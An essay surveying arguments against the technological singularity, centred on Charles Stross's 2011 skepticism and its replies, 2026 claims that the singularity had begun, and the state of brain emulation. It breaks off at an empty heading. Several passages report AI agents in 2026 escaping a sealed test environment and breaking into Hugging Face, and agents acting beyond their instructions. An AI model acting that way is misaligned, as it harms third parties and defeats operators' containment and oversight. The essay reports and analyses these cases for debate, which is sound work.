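# Arguments against the Singularity

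## What is the singularity, and what does a skeptic have to deny?

The (technological) singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for humans to predict or control. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops giving a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Writers about technology borrowed it for a date past which ordinary forecasting would fail. Over almost seventy years they have attached several claims to it, so people who say they reject the singularity have rejected different claims.

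The Polish-American mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in print in 1958, in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". That passage doesn't mention thinking machines. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced them in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell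 them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

Two common terms come from Good's argument. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems then make the next round of improvements. Superintelligence is intelligence far above that of the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

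Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made the singularity famous with a 1993 essay. He agreed with Good that intelligences greater than ours would produce still greater ones on a shorter timescale, but he emphasized the effect on forecasting. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality ...". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

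The best-known dates come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he repeated both predictions in 2024. He derived them from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. He expected that by the early 2030s the world would add about as much computing capacity each year as all living human brains have, but he did not count that as the singularity. He set the singularity at 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote.

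### Three claims under one name

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted these ideas into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. A glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI-safety researchers, pairs them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. Accelerating change is a claim about history, that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the past century is a poor guide to how much the next will bring. Its strong form adds that the curves are smooth enough to extrapolate. The event horizon is a claim about knowledge, that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do, while the intelligence explosion is a claim about a mechanism.

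The three ideas are less compatible than their shared name suggests. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman machines to 2045, which Vinge thought nobody could do. Good's mechanism doesn't need a historical trend. It could start after a century of stagnation if somebody then built the right machine.

An objection to one version of the singularity may not affect the others. Biologists and others have complained that Kurzweil picked the milestones on his charts of evolutionary and technological history to fit his trend line. If they are right, the case for accelerating change is weaker, but Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is unaffected. Good's explosion would be much less likely if each gain in machine intelligence made the next one harder to get. Even then, a single superhuman machine that never improved itself could still be as unpredictable as Vinge feared.

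*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training a new model, while the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building new factories. A critic who shows that better software alone cannot sustain the acceleration has ruled out a software explosion, but would still have to argue against one in which software and chip technology improve together.

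### What the curves look like

Much of the dispute is about whether growth is exponential, hyperbolic or logistic. Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage per period, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the table, each curve starts at 1 and first doubles in about ten years, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

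| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 60 | 64 | – | 39 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

Only the hyperbolic column contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. Its doublings take ten years, then five, then two and a half, and infinitely many of them fit into twenty years. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before the twenty years are up. In practice, a hyperbola would mean very steep growth up to some limit that the formula leaves out.

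An exponential has no special year and no bend or "knee", because every stretch of it is a scaled copy of every other stretch. Kurzweil's 2045 therefore comes from the threshold he chose (the factor of a billion), not from the curve's shape. The logistic column matches the exponential to one decimal place for fifteen years, so a run of good early data cannot show which of the two curves a technology is following. Whether real technologies level off in this way is an empirical question.

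In the table's columns, where x is the level reached, exponential growth adds k·x per year, logistic growth adds k·x·(1 − x/ceiling), and hyperbolic growth adds k·x². Growth proportional to any power of x above 1, even 1.01, reaches infinity in finite time. At a power below 1, growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Good's explosion therefore depends on whether doubling machine intelligence more than doubles the speed of further improvement. The argument has lasted so long partly because there is no agreed scale for measuring when intelligence has doubled.

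### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an explicit argument in his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He uses "AI" for machine intelligence at the human level, "AI+" for machine intelligence above that of the smartest human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse.

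1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The time words are deliberately loose, with "before long" and "before too long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

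Chalmers defends the prediction of AI partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. If they use what he calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems, they will soon get past the human level by improving it. Machine learning looks extendible because its users can enlarge the training or improve the algorithm. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, although it also produces human-level intelligence.

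For the last step he needs a stronger assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and enough repetitions produce AI++. This assumption is probably the part of the argument most open to objection.

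A skeptic can reject any of the premises, or accept them all and name a defeater. A skeptic can also accept Chalmers's conclusion but deny that there will be an intelligence explosion. A world that reached superintelligence after two centuries of steady work would satisfy the conclusion, but it might get there without anything Good would have called an explosion. The passage from human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff, which is hard if it takes days to months and soft if it takes years to decades. Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with either.

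### Five ways to deny it

The boldest denial is the claim that a singularity is impossible. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, has argued that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. If he is right, the argument for the singularity fails at its prediction of AI. A proof of impossibility would settle the question permanently, but impossibility is the hardest of the five denials to establish.

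Another skeptic may hold that a singularity is unwanted. On this view, engineers could build a self-improving machine with aims of its own, but they have no good reason to, or societies will forbid it. This objection accepts Chalmers's premises and supplies a defeater. It has to hold everywhere, since one determined builder would be enough to refute it.

Critics who think the process is self-limiting accept that machines will improve machines but expect the gains to shrink. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain theorist, argued in 2008 that computers can only get so big and run so fast, so a self-improving system would end up where we were going anyway, only a bit sooner. These critics reject either the proportionality thesis or the assumption that there is no ceiling.

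A different objection is that even an extremely intelligent machine would have to wait for experiments, power stations, chip factories and human decisions. These are bottlenecks, slow inputs that limit a whole process however fast the rest becomes. Someone who argues this way can accept Chalmers's conclusion but deny that superintelligence would change everything else as fast as it thinks.

The mildest denial is that the singularity will not happen soon. Skeptics who take this position accept that it is possible but dispute the date, usually because they think too little is known about how minds work. This is also the easiest of the five denials to test, since anyone who gives a date can be proved wrong within their lifetime.

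### "The singularity is here"

In 2026 several people who build AI said that the singularity had already begun. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the *Relentless* podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk wrote a few days later that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that "we are in the Singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded and placed humanity in the singularity's "foothills", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred to speak of "the AI exponential".

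They did not mean the same thing. A year earlier, Altman had written in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that takeoff had started and that people would experience it as a run of improvements that soon become routine. As Fortune (2025) noted, the title put him in or near the camp that expects a slow takeoff, and he made clear that he was not yet describing fully automated self-improvement. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, nevertheless took his podcast remark to mean that AI had crossed the threshold of improving itself. Musk's post contains no definition. If being superhuman at many things were enough, the singularity would have begun in a small way decades ago, with pocket calculators and chess programs.

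Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest statement in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, and printed the text in his newsletter, *Import AI*. He defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until humans find it hard to keep up, and he believes that 2026 brought convincing evidence that this has begun. He cites results in mathematics, biology and robotics, as well as test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the best system's score rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 94%.

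These gains are large, but they measure what the systems can do. Clark's definition concerns how fast science moves, and he expects science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". The news site Report, relaying Reuters in *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), described his singularity less carefully, as AI development outpacing human control, which is much more alarming than science being hard to follow.

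Critics who replied to Altman used their own definitions of the singularity. Altman spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked the analyst Brian Jackson whether this proved Altman right. Jackson said it didn't, because a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task humans had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, also told Altman he was wrong. *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), their university's version of the reply, says this is because AI cannot yet learn while in use or make itself smarter.

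All of these people could be right at once. To refute Altman's gentle version, a skeptic would have to show that AI is not advancing quickly or that it contributes nothing to its own advance, and few would now defend either claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that if the transformation can begin while daily life still looks normal, each new capability can count as a further sign of it. But a skeptic can accept Altman's use of the word without conceding much, because Good's runaway, Vinge's unpredictability and Kurzweil's factor of a billion all still need their own evidence. Strict definitions are easier to refute, but refuting one can leave the others intact. Jackson's objection is sound against a machine rebellion, but it does not answer Clark's version, because a machine that never formed a goal of its own might still speed up research beyond anyone's ability to follow it.

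The people announcing the singularity did not claim that Good's loop had closed, either. Axios reported in August that humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that in May Clark put the chance of an AI system training a more powerful successor with no human involved at about 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. Five months before he told the IMF that the singularity had begun, he therefore saw about a 40% chance that this step, which is central to Good's argument, would not happen by the end of 2028.

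## Will anyone build a machine with aims of its own?

The best-known case that nobody will want a self-improving machine comes from Charles Stross, a British science-fiction writer. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of a family through a singularity. By the end, according to Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity*, the planets of the solar system are turning into one giant computer. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles* ranks the book as the genre's fullest attempt to depict what a singularity would do to human life. Some readers assumed that Stross believed in the singularity and wrote to him on that basis. He corrected them in June 2011 in an essay on his blog, *Charlie's Diary*, which he summarized as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces the essay and the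 start of the readers' discussion.

Stross's three arguments concern AI, mind uploading and simulated worlds. He thinks human-equivalent AI is unlikely because people have little use for it. He argues that uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer, would set off religious conflict and leave the copy badly adapted to its new surroundings. He also argues that nobody can test whether we already live in a simulation. Only the argument about AI is aimed at Good's intelligence explosion.

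Stross wrote that he could not prove that a human-equivalent AI won't rapidly bootstrap itself "to de-facto god-hood", because he would have to show that something very complex, which nobody has really tried, is impossible, so he offered guesses about likelihood instead. He is much firmer in his summary, where he forecasts no hard takeoff, no slow takeoff and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" of any kind. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quoted that passage on 22 June. A few lines after the forecast, Stross softens again and concludes only that it would be unwise to live on the assumption that any of this will arrive in his lifetime.

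A week later, in a follow-up quoted in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, he called the essay "a brief hit and run". He also told commenters that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen" and was mostly tired of its cheerleaders. It seems fair to read his position as "unlikely, and not soon" rather than "never".

### The argument about AI

Put in order, his reasoning goes like this.

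1. The road to superhuman AI leads through human-equivalent AI.
2. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped primates to survive and reproduce.
3. Machines have little use for what helped primates, and neither do the people who pay for machines. Those people want help with human tasks, from something that isn't lazy or moody and has no motives of its own.
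4. A conscious machine would also raise moral questions serious enough that societies might restrict the research.
5. Builders can get an attentive machine by directing its concern at its user, and a machine like that would have no reason to make itself more intelligent.
6. Human-equivalent AI is therefore unlikely, and so is superhuman AI.

In Chalmers's terms, Stross names two defeaters, a lack of interest and a ban. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) sorts claims about the singularity into an Explosion thesis, an Unfriendliness thesis and an Inevitability thesis, and Stross mostly disputes the last. His essay gives little reason to think that a human-equivalent AI with motives of its own, if somebody built one, would not go on to improve itself.

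He raises the moral questions only in a parenthesis, where he asks whether it would be murder to shut down a program that is in some sense conscious, and whether it would be genocide to evolve software towards consciousness with genetic algorithms. These algorithms generate many variants of a program, keep the best and discard the rest. He calls the questions huge show-stoppers, but says only that societies may find it desirable to restrict such work by law, as they already restrict destructive research on human embryos.

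Stross took his remedy from another novelist, Karl Schroeder, and used it in his own novel *Rule 34*. He supposes that consciousness is the way a body models its own internal states. Some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an outside object, so perhaps someone could deliberately build an AI that treats its user as its self. Such an AI might harm its user by accident, but it would be no more likely to attack the user than a healthy person is to shoot himself. It would also be very unlikely to reinvent itself.

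Redirecting the machine's concern raises a moral problem too. Stross doesn't mention slavery, but the blogger Bill Garthright does in a reply also called *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011). He found it hard to imagine a worse slavery than a second consciousness with no self of its own that exists only to serve. If the machine is conscious, the remedy doesn't remove the ethical objection and may well make it worse. If it isn't conscious, Stross's moral questions don't arise, so they can't deter anyone from building it as he hoped.

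A larger difficulty with Stross's argument is that "human-equivalent" has two meanings. It can describe a machine that does what people can do, or one that is made the way people are, with feelings, moods and a will. Stross gives decent reasons to think that few customers want the second kind, but an intelligence explosion requires only the first, above all a machine that can design machines. Other readers made this point immediately, observing that engineers didn't have to copy birds to build machines that fly.

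The appeal to evolution is not enough, because an ability's origin does not determine what it is useful for. Language and planning presumably helped primates survive, and they are also much of what people now want from large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Stross also assumes that builders choose a machine's traits one by one and can simply leave out "the annoying bits". That was a natural assumption in 2011, but developers of LLMs train a system on human writing, see how it behaves and correct it with more training. The resulting system doesn't need sleep, but it has absorbed a great deal of text in which people scheme, complain and defend themselves. "No Malice In It, No Mind In It Either", an essay excerpted in *August 2026 AI links* (2026), treats every eerie line in the reasoning of recent AI agents as something a human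 once said in a similar conversation. The essay offers this explanation as reassurance that no mind is at work, but the explanation is also a reason to doubt that builders can leave out whatever they don't want.

### Goals without consciousness

A machine can have goals without being conscious, though Stross writes of machines that are "conscious and volitional", as if the two went together. A conscious being has experiences, while a system has a goal, in the minimal sense that matters here, if it selects its actions by how well they bring about some result. A chess program does this when it searches for moves that lead to checkmate, and hardly anyone thinks it experiences the game. One reader of Stross's essay brought up Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, whose aliens are intelligent but not sentient.

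Several readers replied to Stross that a machine with a goal has reason to become smarter even if it doesn't care about itself, because better abilities help with almost any task. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued this in general terms in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives".

Suppose a machine has T hours for a job and can first spend c of those hours making itself m times as fast. It will get more done by improving itself first whenever (T − c)·m > T, or T > c·m/(m − 1). The formula doesn't include self-regard, pride or a wish to survive. If doubling its speed takes 20 hours, the threshold is 40 hours. Given 100 hours, a machine that upgraded first would do work that would have taken 160 hours at its old speed. Given ten hours, it would run out of time before finishing the upgrade.

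The same formula partly supports Stross. His examples are a car that shouldn't argue about the destination and a housekeeping robot that shouldn't spend its day watching television. Car trips and chores are short jobs with a clear end, and a machine that does only those has little to gain from becoming cleverer. A machine with a long, open-ended job, such as scientific research, does have a reason to become cleverer. But it would also need the ability and the freedom to change itself, and its builders can try to deny it both.

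A machine that treats its user as its self still has a reason to become more capable. If the user is ill and the machine treats the user's recovery as its own need, a more capable machine will serve that need better. The comparison with a hand fails because hands don't plan. Stross wants machines that take hints and don't need every instruction spelled out. Such a machine has to work out the intermediate steps for itself, and gaining more ability could be one of them. Garthright made a related point. His hand may jerk away from a hot surface before he has noticed the heat, but it doesn't usually decide what is best for him. If a second mind looks after the same person and disagrees with that person about what he needs, someone has to decide, and Stross doesn't say who.

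In the discussion that CodeProject preserves, one reader told Stross that he had considered only whether self-improving AI was possible on a human template, not whether it was possible at all. The reader still thought it would be very hard, since a system would have to raise its own intelligence quickly without breaking itself and without a model to work from. The reply agreed about the difficulty and added that the human brain may be so specialized for running a "shaved plains ape" that nobody can easily adjust it. The copy omits names, but the reply is evidently from Stross, because it also answers a question about charity that another reader had put to him. His point about specialization is a good reason to expect trouble with copied brains, but it doesn't apply to a design not based on the brain, which is what the reader had asked about.

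Another commenter described the traditional argument against Stross's position, which is that consciousness may be necessary for abilities people want in a machine, such as understanding language, taking hints, driving a car or playing chess. Builders would then produce conscious machines whether they wanted to or not. The commenter thought this increasingly unlikely, because machines could already do half of these things without consciousness. Machines have since become far better at the rest. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody can show that these systems lack it, but the record favors Stross's view that a machine can have useful abilities without a human-like mind.

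That success undermines his conclusion, though. If a machine can drive, converse and write programs without being conscious or having a will of its own, it might also be able to do AI research that way. The lack of a market for artificial people would then not delay machines that can do research.

The economist Robin Hanson, a skeptic of the intelligence explosion whose essay Stross had linked to, made a similar complaint in *Stross on Singularity*, calling Stross's piece "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Most thoughtful believers, he wrote, would agree that programmers would design AI to be solicitous and to avoid human failings. That agreement leaves open when AI will appear, how fast it will improve, whether the improvement will stay concentrated in one place and how fast the economy will grow as a result. Hanson is right that a machine's unlikeness to people settles none of these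 questions. He is less fair when he suggests that Stross hardly disagrees with the believers. Stross disagrees about timing, since he expects no human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though his reasons concern only one kind of machine.

### One willing builder

Even if most people don't want a machine with its own aims, somebody may. A reader signing as Simon commented under the essay that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build one tomorrow "and damn the consequences". Garthright could not see why anyone would want computers as peers or masters, but he found it "hard to imagine that no one would do it, if it were actually possible."

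Stross's comparison with embryo research shows that a taboo can keep most scientists away from forbidden experiments, but not all of them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, despite a broad consensus among his colleagues against doing so. A rogue geneticist affects only a handful of children, but a single successful AI project would produce a program that others could copy.

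The reply that one builder is enough has a weakness, because it assumes the builder can afford the work. Simon's half a dozen friends could not have trained a leading AI system of 2026, which takes data centers that only a few companies and states can pay for. Governments can also regulate a few large organizations far more easily than many hobbyists. An argument from lack of interest could therefore hold even if a few enthusiasts wanted to build such a machine, provided that the organizations with the money did not.

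Knowing that someone is willing to build such a machine also doesn't let us predict when it will be built. Simon wrote that if people are clever enough to do it, they will do it "eventually". Stross could accept that and still expect it not to happen in his lifetime.

### What the laboratories want

The claim about incentives looked reasonable for some years. Ramez Naam, another science-fiction writer, made it in a post that first appeared on Stross's blog and was later updated as *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. "Lack of incentives means very little strong AI work is happening", he wrote, where "strong AI" means a machine with general, human-like intelligence rather than skill at one task. He added that a hard takeoff would be unlikely even if someone did develop strong AI, a claim that doesn't depend on incentives.

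The incentives have changed. OpenAI's September 2026 post "Research acceleration" gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. The target is very good evidence that OpenAI wants a machine that does the work on which Good's loop depends, though poor evidence that it will succeed in building one. OpenAI is also one of the few organizations able to pay for the attempt.

People inside the laboratories describe the same ambition, sometimes with alarm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists have accepted such statements with too little scrutiny, assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. This objection is strong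 against Coxon's forecast that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but much weaker against his testimony about what his employers were trying to do, which an employee is well placed to know.

Laboratories are taking different routes to human-level AI. The writer Alberto Romero, excerpted in *August 2026 AI links*, hypothesizes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind doubts that coding agents, AI systems that write programs with little supervision, will lead to it by automating AI research. According to Romero, Hassabis puts his hopes in "world models", systems that simulate how the physical world behaves. Even if Romero is right, Hassabis still wants a machine as capable as a person in every field, which Stross and Naam thought people had little reason to build.

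Stross expected ethical concerns about machine consciousness to deter developers, but these have not held the laboratories back either. The fears that Coxon stirred up in September were about human deaths, as is the estimate by Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, that the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years is above 10%. Stross thought that disaster threatened only if people harbored self-destructive impulses. Coxon's account of the industry suggests that people who fear the outcome may build the machines anyway, because each company has a rival to keep up with.

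Stross was much more accurate about what the products would be like. He expected "increasingly solicitous machines" with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Companies now sell assistants that answer questions, draft letters and write software on request, and present them as help. Andrew Stellman, in an essay for the technical publisher O'Reilly that *August 2026 AI links* also excerpts, describes programmers who direct fleets of AI agents much as managers direct staff. He insists that a human should be responsible for the result and judge whether it is right, which closely fits Stross's description.

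Stross missed that people can use an obedient tool to improve AI. An engineer who tells a coding agent to make the next model train faster is using it as Stross predicted, to do a task the engineer cares about. If the next model is a better coding agent, the engineer can give it the same instruction. Recursive self-improvement doesn't require any of these systems to want it, because the company can want it instead, and companies have plenty of reasons to. Stross's argument about motives can't settle how far this has gone in practice or whether each gain leads to further gains, which have to be measured.

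### Agents that exceed their instructions

In 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly acted beyond their instructions, most famously in the break-in at Hugging Face. These cases count against a defender of Stross who could accept all the points above and still argue that the machines remain servants.

Such behavior counts against Stross's assumption that a machine without a self to compete with ours would stay within its role except by accident. An agent doesn't need to be conscious to break into another company's computers without its operators' authorization. It only has to treat the intrusion as a way to complete its assigned task. Stross's safeguard would not have helped much either, because it protects the user, and the people who ran the computers at Hugging Face were not the agents' users.

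The same behavior is weak evidence that machines have acquired aims of their own, because the agents chose the means but were given the task. To show that a system had its own aims, an investigator would want to see it pursue the same unassigned result across many unrelated tasks, even when this made it worse at the assigned task. A record of one test in which agents overreached can't establish that. Nor can it show that the agents wanted to become more intelligent, which is the aim Stross thought a servant would lack.

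"No Malice In It, No Mind In It Either" goes further and describes the Hugging Face attack as millions of blind shoves at a million doors, of which one happened to open. It attributes the danger to speed, persistence and the surrounding software that kept the system working towards its goal. This description may underrate the planning involved, but it still includes a goal and a process that moves towards it, which the replies to Stross said would be enough.

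### Stross on current AI

Stross was still a skeptic in December 2025, when he wrote in *Charlie's Diary* that "today's LLMs are not intelligent". He thinks they imitate the form of an answer, which makes them very good at producing plausible arguments. He says a chief executive's job is largely to settle arguments between other people, so executives mistake the imitation for the real thing and order their staff to use it. He cites a study in which software developers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had worked 19% slower.

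This is in effect a new version of the claim that nobody needs such machines. The demand is now undeniable, so Stross attributes it to buyers' poor judgment. He may be right about some of the buyers. But the study he relies on can only describe tools that existed by 2025, and a result about programmers' speed is weak evidence of what later systems can do. Even so, his explanation doesn't restore the defeater he had in 2011, because money that executives spend by mistake still pays for research.

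His two unfinished novels, *Ghost Engine* and *Starter Pack*, take place in a future with no general AI, no uploading and no singularity. The setting is not a forecast, since it also has interstellar travel by what he calls a magic technology, and he says he chose it because readers want escape in bad times.

In a later piece on why he doesn't use AI in his writing (listed in *August 2026 AI links* under 1 August 2026), he discussed consciousness again and said he saw "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience". He argued that they have no bodies and no way to connect the words they manipulate with things in the world, and that people see minds in them because we evolved to suspect an intention behind whatever we notice. Many researchers would agree with him about sentience. But if he is right, then by his own reasoning switching one of these systems off isn't murder and breeding better ones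 isn't genocide, so the moral objections he once expected to stop the work don't apply to it.

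## Does the singularity rest on religious ideas about uploaded minds and simulated worlds?

Stross's other two arguments are about mind uploading and the idea that we already live in a simulation. He aimed them at hopes he had encountered in the 1990s on Extropians, a mailing list popular with programmers. Twenty years after *Accelerando* came out, he told AFP that the list's members were keen on self-improving AI, the singularity, space colonies and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. He believes that Kurzweil "strip-mined" their conversations for his books. If the singularity comes from that mailing list, it may be closer to a faith than to a forecast, as Stross has also charged.

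### A holy war over uploads

In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross grants that uploading is "not obviously impossible" unless one thinks mind and body are separate substances. But he thinks a working upload would refute the belief in an immortal soul, and he predicts "a holy war to end holy wars" before the technology becomes widespread.

Stross explained why in the comments. If people have immaterial souls, a brain scan might leave the soul behind. The copy would then be a soulless imitation, and believers would say that uploading kills people. Or the scan might carry the soul along and trap it in a box, away from God. If people have no souls, the dead whom believers hope to meet again have ceased to exist. Stross thought many people would find all of these possibilities intolerable.

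The first of these possibilities weakens his claim about refutation, because a believer could hear an upload tell jokes and reminisce and still hold that the soul had gone elsewhere. One commenter, who said he believed in an immortal soul, replied that Christians had long discussed intelligent beings without souls, such as the dwarfs of legend. Another pointed out that religion has survived widespread abortion. Bitter conflict over uploading seems likely, but the conflict over abortion has mostly produced laws that differ from place to place, and the conflict over uploading might do the same.

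Stross says little about the law of uploading, but his questions about the rights of conscious AI would be harder to dismiss if the AI remembered being a citizen with a house and a family.

Stross also suspects that the body will be harder to copy than the mind. He quotes Hans Moravec, a roboticist who popularized uploading. Moravec compared a human mind among programs built for a digital world to a person in a diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. He expected uploaded people to streamline themselves under economic pressure, but Stross thinks our inborn attachment to living nature would keep drawing them back to the real world, or to a simulation they couldn't tell from it.

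### What copying a brain requires

Researchers call the technical goal whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer would remember as much of the event as the writer does.

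Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain, then map how the neurons connect, and finally build a computer model that fits both sets of data. The mapping destroys the brain, so a person uploaded this way would die before the copy existed. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice. Software then traces the neurons and their synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of the brain.

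| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete | about half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | complete | part of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million in the brain | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion in the brain | about 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | tiny samples from patients |

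Mapping the fly's brain took 33 person-years of proofreading because the tracing software makes mistakes. The mouse map, which the MICrONS consortium published in April 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail* (Naddaf, 2025) reports that the map's makers are testing ways to map the whole mouse brain. Researchers have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

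The cost of mapping the connections between neurons is falling fast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. Human neurons are much larger and more tangled than a fish larva's, so both totals are probably too low for the technology they assume.

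*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates scanning a particular brain from working out how its parts function, and scanning may turn out to be easier. A wiring diagram alone isn't enough to work out function, because it doesn't show how strongly one neuron drives another. Researchers can scan dead tissue slowly, but they have to record a living brain's activity as it happens, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. For a human brain, researchers would have to infer most of the activity from the structure, and they don't yet know how to do that even in small animals.

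The computing is further along than the brain data. Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, describes the largest attempt so far in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so about five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. But the team extrapolated the wiring from a medical scan of one author's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. The model also had only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses per neuron as a real brain, so although it had as many neurons as a human brain, it did not reproduce anyone's mind.

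A collaboration that includes the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, presented a more detailed model in November 2025. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex that tracks the voltage within each neuron's branches. The published map covers 0.2% of a mouse brain, so most of the model's wiring can't have come from tracing real connections.

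Even a fly's brain has not been fully emulated. Researchers at Berkeley used the fly's complete connectome to build a model that responds to simulated sugar much as a real fly's brain does. But they silenced most of the virtual brain to get a clean feeding response, and the model doesn't fly, court or learn.

The Allen Institute reported in May 2026, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human brain in a few decades. Schons found the idea absurd in 2023 but changed his mind after advances in microscopy, neuron labelling and automated proofreading. These estimates come from people who want the field to grow, but the one for the fly and zebrafish will be easy to check by 2034. The estimates also suggest that Kurzweil was too early in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he called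 the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for uploading a human being.

### The simulation argument

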